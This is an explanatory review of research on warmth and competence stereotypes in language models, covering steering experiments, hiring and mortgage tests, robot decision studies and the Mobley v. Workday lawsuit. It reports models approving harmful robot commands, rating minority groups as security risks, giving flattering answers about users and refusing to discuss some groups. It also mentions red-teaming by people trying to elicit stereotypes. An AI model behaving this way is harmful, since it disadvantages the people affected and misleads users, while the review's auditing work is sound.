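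### What changed when researchers steered the heads

The researchers then steered the heads while the model wrote. In a scene where a CEO meets a stranger, lowering warmth made the CEO guarded, and raising it made the CEO friendly and helpful. Changing competence turned an intern's research talk from hesitant to confident.

In a larger test, the model wrote reviews of professors of different races and genders, and a program scored how communal the language was, a quality close to warmth. The average score rose from 57.5 to 86.7 when the researchers raised warmth and fell to 40.4 when they lowered it. However, scores for reviews of Hispanic men rose in both cases.

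Wu, Li and Xue measured emotions only before steering. After steering, they measured how the model described people, but for competence they give only examples. They did not ask the steered model how society treats a group or have it make decisions about anyone, and they report no comparison with steering in random directions. The experiment is good evidence that these heads can affect how warmly a model portrays someone, but it provides no evidence about help, attack, cooperation or exclusion.

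A direction labelled "warmth" may also represent other qualities. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) examined warmth in a model's own tone. Steering the model to be less sycophantic also made it less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the sycophancy and warmth directions.

### Impressions of the person writing

A model could also represent the person writing to it as warm or competent. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested three small open models for this. They use "impression" as an analogy and do not suggest that a model perceives anyone.

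Each model wrote about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". The researchers showed the model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer. When they asked about "me", the answers matched the original traits only 48% to 52% of the time for warmth and 52% to 57% for competence, which is close to chance. The models nearly always gave a flattering answer. When they asked about a text's author, the figures rose to 62% to 81% for warmth and 60% to 65% for competence.

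Linear probes did better, with about 80–90% accuracy for warmth and 75–85% for competence. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on the correct answers. Still, a model's polite answer about a user does not reliably show what information the model holds.

Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, rated the quality of each reply. The odds of a higher rating were 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for writers the probe scored as certainly warm as for those it scored as certainly cold. For competence, the range was 1.4 to 2.5. Replies to writers who seemed incompetent also contained two to three times as many hedging and other vague or inflated words. For warmth, the results on hedging differed between models.

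A worse reply could count as passive harm, which should depend on competence according to the BIAS map, but warmth predicted reply quality more strongly in all three models. The messages may explain why warmth and competence both predict quality, since a rude or confused question is harder to answer well regardless of how the model represents its author. Deas and McKeown controlled for length but did not steer the models' impressions, so the results are correlational.

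The results for dialect matter more for disadvantaged groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes gave tweets lower scores for competence, and to a lesser extent for warmth, the more the tweets resembled African American English. The same happened when paired texts had the same content in different dialects, so the topic can't explain it. The researchers did not test whether these impressions led to worse replies for speakers of the dialect.

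Models can also infer a user's group from stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or traits stereotypically associated with a group. Even when users had stated their gender, the model's internal representation of it sometimes shifted towards the stereotype, as with a man who talked about designing clothes. Steering moved the representation back towards the stated identity. A similar intervention on the model's impression of competence could test whether that impression affects the reply.

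### Removing warmth and competence

Before chatbots became common, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce bias by removing warmth and competence altogether. The usual method removed a direction for one characteristic, such as gender, and needed a new list of words for every other group. Their method, described in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, instead used word pairs such as "able" and "unable" or "sociable" and "unsociable", without naming any group. They worked with word embeddings, not a language model.

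The main test compared how closely professions were associated with two sets of words, such as male and female words. A score of 1 means that both sets rank the professions identically. The best method raised the score from 0.83 to 0.97 for gender, from 0.69 to 0.96 for race and from 0.30 to 0.95 for age. Removing each group's own direction worked only slightly better.

But a simpler method that completely removed the warmth and competence directions left the scores almost unchanged, at 0.83, 0.74 and 0.34. The successful method also added the same set of numbers to every word's embedding, which may have made the rankings more alike for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. A second test, which used analogies, showed no consistent improvement. The embeddings also became less useful, as accuracy on one standard set of analogies fell from 39% to 29%.

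In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) further trained a language model to make it less likely to portray minority groups as cold or incompetent. This reduced stereotypes without harming the model's performance on other tasks, but they presented the method as a prototype.

Later work has mostly returned to directions for particular groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details to hiring prompts created gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. When they set the race and gender directions inside open models to a neutral midpoint, the gaps fell below 2.5%. So information about race and gender helped cause the gaps, though the experiment does not show whether warmth or competence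 played a part.

Smaller interventions may do little to reduce stereotyping. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found that switching off individual internal features never made a stereotyped sentence more than 2.4% less likely, and about half the time made it more likely. Stereotypes seem to be spread across many parts of a model, which is a reason to study directions rather than single features.

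### Changing competence and observing a decision

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closest to testing whether a representation of competence affects treatment. They calculated an "expertise" direction by comparing a model's representations of statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those of statements by beginners. They then steered three small models along this direction while the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés. The table shows the share of candidates hired.

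| Model | Expertise lowered | No change | Expertise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering against the expertise direction reduced hiring in all three models, as expected if low perceived competence leads to exclusion. But directions for other qualities useful at work mostly resembled the expertise direction, and steering with adaptability or collaboration also affected hiring. The expertise direction may therefore partly represent how good a candidate is overall. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so steering can change a decision through a quality the model does not normally rely on.

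In the experiment's hiring task, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender, so there was also no unequal treatment to explain. When users asked work-related questions and stated their group, expertise scores did vary, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the usual stereotype. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, scores were high for low-income, Black and Hispanic users.

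A model can treat groups equally and still contain information that could produce discrimination. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved about 27% of each group. They then steered the model's internal representations of approved white applicants towards those of Black applicants, and at the strongest setting nearly all the approvals became refusals. Steering approved Black applicants the other way had little effect, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the refusals.

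That setting added as much as 40 times the average difference between the two groups of names, far more than a name alone would produce. Directions based on names from the same racial group had much less effect, but they were also much shorter, so the same multiplier added a smaller amount. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about Black applicants were easier to change. The result is stronger evidence that the model is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation than that the direction causes its ordinary decisions.

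Disability may be a better case for testing the BIAS map, because it involves unequal treatment and a group that people tend to see as warm but not competent. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training increased an advantage for female and Black candidates but worsened a penalty for disabled ones. At the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, the training shifted the representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring and the representations of gender and race towards higher odds.

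One would expect this if being liked did not protect disabled people from exclusion, but Wang and colleagues did not measure warmth or competence. They point to the training data instead. In Olmo-3's safety examples, text advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than text advocating gender equality and 40% less common than text advocating racial equality.

### A test of cause

A study of blame is a good template for the missing experiment. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes for five factors that affect blame, including whether a person intended an action and could have prevented its outcome. They tested the probes on new types of scenario and removed the overlap between the five probe directions before steering. They also compared each direction with a random one and with one from a probe trained on shuffled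 labels. The probes could read some of the five factors from the models' internal states, and steering these factors affected the models' judgements as the theory of human blame predicts.

To apply this design to the BIAS map, researchers could start with a decision in which a model treats disabled applicants worse than otherwise identical applicants without a disability. They would learn directions for warmth and competence from invented groups, check them on real groups, and remove their overlap with each other and with general liking. Then they would replace the model's competence value for each disabled applicant with its value for the matching applicant without a disability, which keeps the change within a realistic range.

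Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model selects 60% of non-disabled applicants and 50% of disabled applicants for interview, and that raising the competence value in its internal representation of disabled applicants increases their rate to 58%. Eight points of the ten-point gap would then depend on the competence representation, provided that changes of the same size in random directions had little effect. Lowering the value for non-disabled applicants should reduce their interview rate by a similar amount.

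The BIAS map also predicts that changing competence will mainly affect cooperation and exclusion, while changing warmth will mainly affect help and attack. Testing this would require decisions of all four kinds. To test the role of emotion, researchers would need to find a representation of pity towards the applicant and hold it constant while changing competence. If exclusion then stayed the same, this would mean that competence affects exclusion through pity, as it does in people according to the theory.

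## How the associations could harm disadvantaged groups

The argument that these associations harm people has five steps:

1. Language models reproduce the content of human stereotypes.
2. They also link those stereotypes to emotions and treatment.
3. These links affect what the models write or decide.
4. The models' text and decisions reach people.
5. Those people end up worse off.

If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 33% chance that the whole argument is true. Models could still harm disadvantaged groups even if the argument is wrong, because a hiring system can discriminate for reasons unrelated to warmth or competence.

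### How strong each step is

The evidence that models reproduce stereotypes is strong, and it extends beyond English. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models on Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people of different ethnic backgrounds. Most models showed stereotypical associations. The strongest concerned social class, where average ratings of Straattaal and the comparison variety differed by more than 40 units. One model's ratings differed by about 10 units in the opposite direction.

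The evidence for the second step is mixed. The older models in StereoMap linked warmth with help and competence with cooperation but did not reproduce the human pattern for pity.

Models treat groups differently in many experiments, although some favour the disadvantaged group. Changing a model's internal representation of expertise can change whom it hires. The third step lacks an experiment that traces an existing gap between groups to warmth or competence.

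The fourth step is easy to support in general but harder to support in detail. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026) reports that surveys have found more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring. But many of these tools may not be language models, and an employer can buy hiring software without turning on its AI features.

The last step, harm to actual people, is the hardest to establish. Most experiments use invented applicants, so nobody gains or loses a job. In studies of real applicants, researchers need to know what would have happened without the model, since a human recruiter might have rejected the same people.

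### Whether a stereotype is already a harm

The last step also depends on what counts as harm. Jeoung and colleagues reasonably hold that encoding stereotypes is not a problem in itself. A model that screens posts for prejudice, for example, has to encode stereotypes to recognise them.

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, describe three kinds of harm from stereotypes. Stereotypes can deny people an equal place in society, give them an unfair share of benefits and burdens, or distress those who know how others see them. Only the second harm requires a decision about who gets what. Fraser and her co-authors add that favourable stereotypes can harm too. For instance, the belief that all women are nurturing pushes women into caring roles whether or not they want them or are good at them.

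*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) provides some direct evidence of distress. Participants tried to get models to produce stereotypes about their own group. Afterwards, they reported much more distress (an increase of about 1.1 standard deviations) and less confidence that others valued their group. The published statistics imply that the study had only about 20 participants. They were deliberately looking for offensive text, so ordinary users probably experience less distress.

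Stereotypes can also grow stronger as people repeat them. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) cites experiments in which people passed a story from person to person in a chain. People tended to keep details that fitted a stereotype, and shared expectations could make the story more stereotypical. Text from a model could start or join such a chain.

The two positions are mostly compatible, because one is about what a model contains and the other is about what people read. An association harms nobody if it never affects a model's output, but a stereotyped story can hurt or mislead its readers even if nobody bases a decision on it. There is better evidence for this harm to readers than for people losing jobs or services because of a model's stereotypes.

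### When a model decides

#### Robots

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) examined, without using a physical robot, what could happen if a language model chose a robot's actions. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about a robot's task and a person, along with a few possible endings. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each ending and assumed that the robot would carry out the most probable one.

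They varied the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. They tested text-davinci-003, which StereoMap had also tested, and Mistral 7B, a small open model.

In one task, language models chose a robot's facial expression. Text-davinci-003 chose pity for blind and "mute" people, sadness for paralysed people and amputees, and a happy or neutral face for everyone else. Mistral 7B chose pity for disabled and paralysed people, sadness for old people, fear for Arabs, and disgust for Iraqis, Christians, Muslims and Jews.

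In other tasks, the robot had to choose between two people. The table shows the probability of choosing a non-disabled person minus the probability of choosing a disabled one, averaged over both orders of mentioning them. A positive number means the model was more likely to choose the non-disabled person.

| Robot's choice | text-davinci-003 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask to carry a heavy box | 0.98 | -0.33 |
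| Whom to ask to cook dinner | 0.67 | -0.35 |
| Whom to ask to do laundry | 0.66 | -0.25 |
| Whom to ask to take notes | 0.30 | -0.40 |
| Whom to ask to serve coffee | 0.27 | -0.48 |
| Whom to help with hotel luggage | -0.97 | -0.28 |
| Whom to approach in a museum | -0.37 | 0.24 |

Text-davinci-003 chose disabled people to receive help and non-disabled people to give it. The BIAS map predicts this combination of help and exclusion for pitied groups. Helping a disabled guest with luggage may be sensible, but the model also preferred not to ask disabled people to cook, almost regardless of the disability.

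The same model's answers in StereoMap did not show this combination, which is another reason to test a model's behavior as well as its descriptions of society.

Mistral 7B, by contrast, usually chose the disabled person, both for work and for help with luggage. It also tended to choose members of other less powerful groups for most tasks, so it may simply have favoured the less common description.

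Some results resembled the way despised groups are treated. Mistral 7B gave high security risk ratings to Black, Arab, Romani, Muslim and Jewish people, among others. A patrol robot that acted on such ratings could expose people in these groups to searches or arrest. Text-davinci-003 gave low trust ratings to "Gypsy" people but not to "Romani" people, though both words refer to the same group.

*LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* (Petrova, 2025) reports a second set of tests, in which models judged whether commands were acceptable. Every model approved at least one command that could cause severe harm, and several approved taking away a person's wheelchair or cane. Disabled people would suffer most from this failure even if a model had no stereotypes and treated every group alike.

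These models are old, and the discrimination tests stated the person's group outright. A real robot might get this information from conversation or a camera, or not have it at all. The results therefore show what could go wrong with a careless design, but not how often robots discriminate.

#### Hiring software in court

The best-known case about a deployed system is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was hired for none of them, with some rejections arriving within hours.

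The judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on the theory of "disparate impact", which covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately affect a protected group. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases. Workday denies this.

In June 2026, the judge also let a disability claim go ahead. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs say the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

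The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, which the court is due to hear on March 9, 2027.

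Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly had bad outcomes everywhere, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the two groups of employers had equal rejection rates, which would be good evidence that the features made little difference.

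Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The court has not ruled on whether anyone suffered discrimination. Even a ruling against Workday might not tell us much about warmth and competence, since Workday's features match applications to job postings and may work quite differently from a chatbot.

Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that people submitted more than 356 million job applications through Workday's software in 2024. Workday's AI scored an unknown share of them, but a small bias in a system this large could affect many people.

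### When a model advises a person who decides

Employers often use AI to recommend candidates and leave the choice to a person. A biased recommendation does no harm if the person ignores it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ignore biased recommendations.

In one experiment, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. One candidate was unqualified. Of the other four, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, so anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to choose two from one pair and one from the other. All the candidates had men's names.

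The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves. For the moderate bias, they copied the preferences of three real models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Participants who favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25% |
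| Only other candidates | 9% |

The moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants copied them almost exactly. Participants followed the extremely biased recommendations slightly less closely. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted their choices towards them.

Wilson and colleagues also measured participants' own beliefs, using competence questions from the stereotype content model. On average, participants associated white people with higher status than Black or Hispanic people. Yet without AI they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, and their individual beliefs did not help predict their choices. A biased model could therefore lead people to act on a stereotype when they otherwise would not have.

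Participants had nothing at stake, and the time limit may have encouraged them to follow the recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. The two studies suggest that human judgement helps most when people form it before seeing a recommendation, although neither tested this directly.

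This route may matter more than full automation, because Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The experiment is direct evidence that model bias can change people's decisions, but it tested racial bias and used a ready-made list of recommendations, so it doesn't show whether a kind but condescending summary of a disabled applicant would have the same effect.

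A model's advice can also affect job applicants before an employer considers any of them individually. *BiasLab* (2026) found that models consulted on workplace questions, including how to view gaps in employment, tend to favour one side consistently rather than summarise the evidence neutrally. If a manager based hiring rules on advice that was biased against gaps, the rules would disadvantage people who had stopped work because they were ill or caring for a relative.

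### When a model stands in for people

Some researchers use language models to predict how people will behave or feel, which is cheaper than asking them. Azeem and colleagues mention a project that predicts how much people will trust a robot. They also cite Agnew and co-authors, who argue that using artificial participants conflicts with the aims of representing, including and understanding people.

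Errors in the simulation could then affect policy. Suppose a city wants to know which residents face exclusion and asks a model instead of surveying them. If the model linked exclusion mainly to being seen as cold, as Bard did in StereoMap, the city might pay for a campaign against hostility and overlook elderly and disabled people, whom others like but leave out. Groups that the model refused to discuss could be missing from the results.

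There appears to be no documented case of a policy that harmed a group in this way. The evidence is that models' answers contain errors and that researchers already use models as substitutes.

### What the theory adds to a count of negative words

The BIAS map suggests which kinds of harm an audit would miss if it only counted the hostile or unfavourable words in a model's text about each group.

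| How people see the group | Likely tone | Treatment to check | What a word count may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, not competent (pitied) | Kind, possibly condescending | Lower expectations, fewer opportunities, decisions made on the person's behalf | Nearly everything, because the words are pleasant |
| Neither (despised) | Cold or hostile | Refusals, neglect, suspicion, punishment | Neglect, because silence contains no words |
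| Competent, not warm (envied) | Respectful | Blame when something goes wrong | Hostility that appears only in a crisis |

An audit could test for hostility towards envied groups by asking a model to explain a company's success, then telling it that the company has collapsed and asking who is responsible. If the model praised Asian and white managers equally for the success but blamed Asian managers more for the collapse, a test that covered only the success would have missed the problem.

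An employer can compare interview rates without the theory, and outcomes already matter in discrimination law. The theory is more useful when there is no single decision to count, as in career advice or conversations with a care assistant. It also gives auditors a reason not to take a kind tone as evidence of fair treatment.

#### A worked case

Suppose an employer uses a model to summarise applications for an analyst job and recommend whom to interview. An auditor writes 400 pairs of applications. The two in each pair are identical, except that one lists membership of a network for disabled graduates and the other lists an ordinary graduate network. The model processes each application separately. All the results below are invented.

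| Measure | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable words per summary | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Words such as "kind" or "inspiring" per summary | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Words about skill per summary | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Model offers help with the application | 72% | 31% |
| Model recommends an interview | 41% | 52% |
| Model suggests a more junior job | 18% | 6% |

The model uses slightly fewer unfavourable words about disabled applicants and offers them more help. But it writes less about their skills and recommends 44 fewer of them for interview.

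To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor looks at the pairs in which the model recommended only one of the two applicants. Suppose it recommended only the disabled applicant in 26 pairs and only the other applicant in 70. If disability made no difference, these 96 pairs should divide about evenly. The difference divided by the square root of the total is

(70 − 26) / √96 = 4.5.

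Chance alone would produce a value above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time, and a value of 4.5 extremely rarely. The auditor can therefore conclude that the disability network affected the recommendations.

This would show discrimination, but not that pity caused it. The model might have learned from past hiring decisions, or it might rate the ordinary network more highly. Repeating the test with several other signs of disability would help rule out the second explanation. The auditor should also replace the network with an 18-month employment gap, because an applicant who never mentions a disability may still have one.

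The same design works for older applicants. The auditor could change the graduation year and remove some early jobs so that both people have the same relevant experience. The theory predicts friendly summaries here too, perhaps with praise for loyalty and doubts about learning new software. The auditor could measure outcomes such as interviews, offers of training and suggestions to consider a less demanding role.

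### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to test how a system treats people, including any passive harm, as well as its tone. For a hiring system, this means measuring who gets no interview, no reply or only a junior role. For a chatbot, an auditor could check who gets shorter answers or less ambitious advice, and who isn't invited to decide for themselves. Experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest that the test should cover unwanted roles as well as desirable ones.

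Azeem and colleagues treat a robot as unsafe if its model approves even one harmful command, as an engineer would ground an aircraft after one critical failure. Discrimination needs a different standard because it usually appears only across many decisions, so one rejected applicant proves little. According to Petrova, the researchers want independent safety certification before such robots enter homes or workplaces. Certification would need to include both kinds of test.

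Auditors also need to know which groups each applicant belongs to. The Workday data contained no ages, so nobody could use it to compare outcomes by age. An employer could collect age and disability information separately, keep it from the model and the recruiters, and use it only for audits. Applicants may be unwilling to disclose a disability, so tests with invented applications are a useful supplement.

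Human review is a common safeguard, but the résumé experiment shows that it can fail. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring human review are not enough, because people can't reliably notice and correct the bias they absorb from AI. Having reviewers choose candidates before they see the AI's recommendations might help, but this needs testing.

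Wilson and colleagues tested one intervention, in which some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. This test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The likelihood of choosing candidates who went against the stereotype rose by about 13%. The overall interaction was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the benefit is uncertain.

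Another option is to show people examples that contradict a stereotype. Fraser and colleagues cite a comparison of 17 ways to reduce stereotypical thinking, in which methods of this kind worked best overall. The comparison measured people's associations, and changing those may not change how they treat anyone. A poorly chosen example can also replace one limiting image with another, as when a cold-hearted career woman is used to contradict the stereotype of the nurturing housewife. For a pitied group, a better example would be someone both competent and warm.

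Laws can make employers take these tests seriously. *BiasLab* recommends evaluating a model's advice before using it in hiring, and notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that New York City can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation of its law on hiring tools. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. These rules give employers a reason to look for bias, but they are not evidence that applicants are treated more fairly.

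#### Keeping knowledge of discrimination

Removing stereotypes from a model might also remove its knowledge of discrimination. A model that can't connect disability with exclusion would give poor advice to a disabled person whose employer keeps passing them over. Bard's refusals to discuss poor Black people show that caution can make a disadvantaged group harder to talk about.

In the robot study, text-davinci-003 gave low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people, among others, but rarely to disadvantaged groups. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, because disabled people and ethnic minorities are often more vulnerable in disasters. A model that didn't account for this might send help to the wrong place. But group membership is a crude measure of need, and a rescue robot would do better to check who is trapped or unable to walk.

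The objection is strongest against methods that stop a model from mentioning or representing a group at all. For example, the stricter instructions that Goel and colleagues tried made models mention identity less overall. Developers could instead let a model explain discrimination but prevent it from using group membership to lower its expectations of a person.

An audit can check both abilities. In the worked case, the auditor would ask the model what barriers disabled applicants face and how an employer could remove them, then repeat the 400 paired applications. A successful change to the model would close the gap in interviews without making its answers about those barriers worse.
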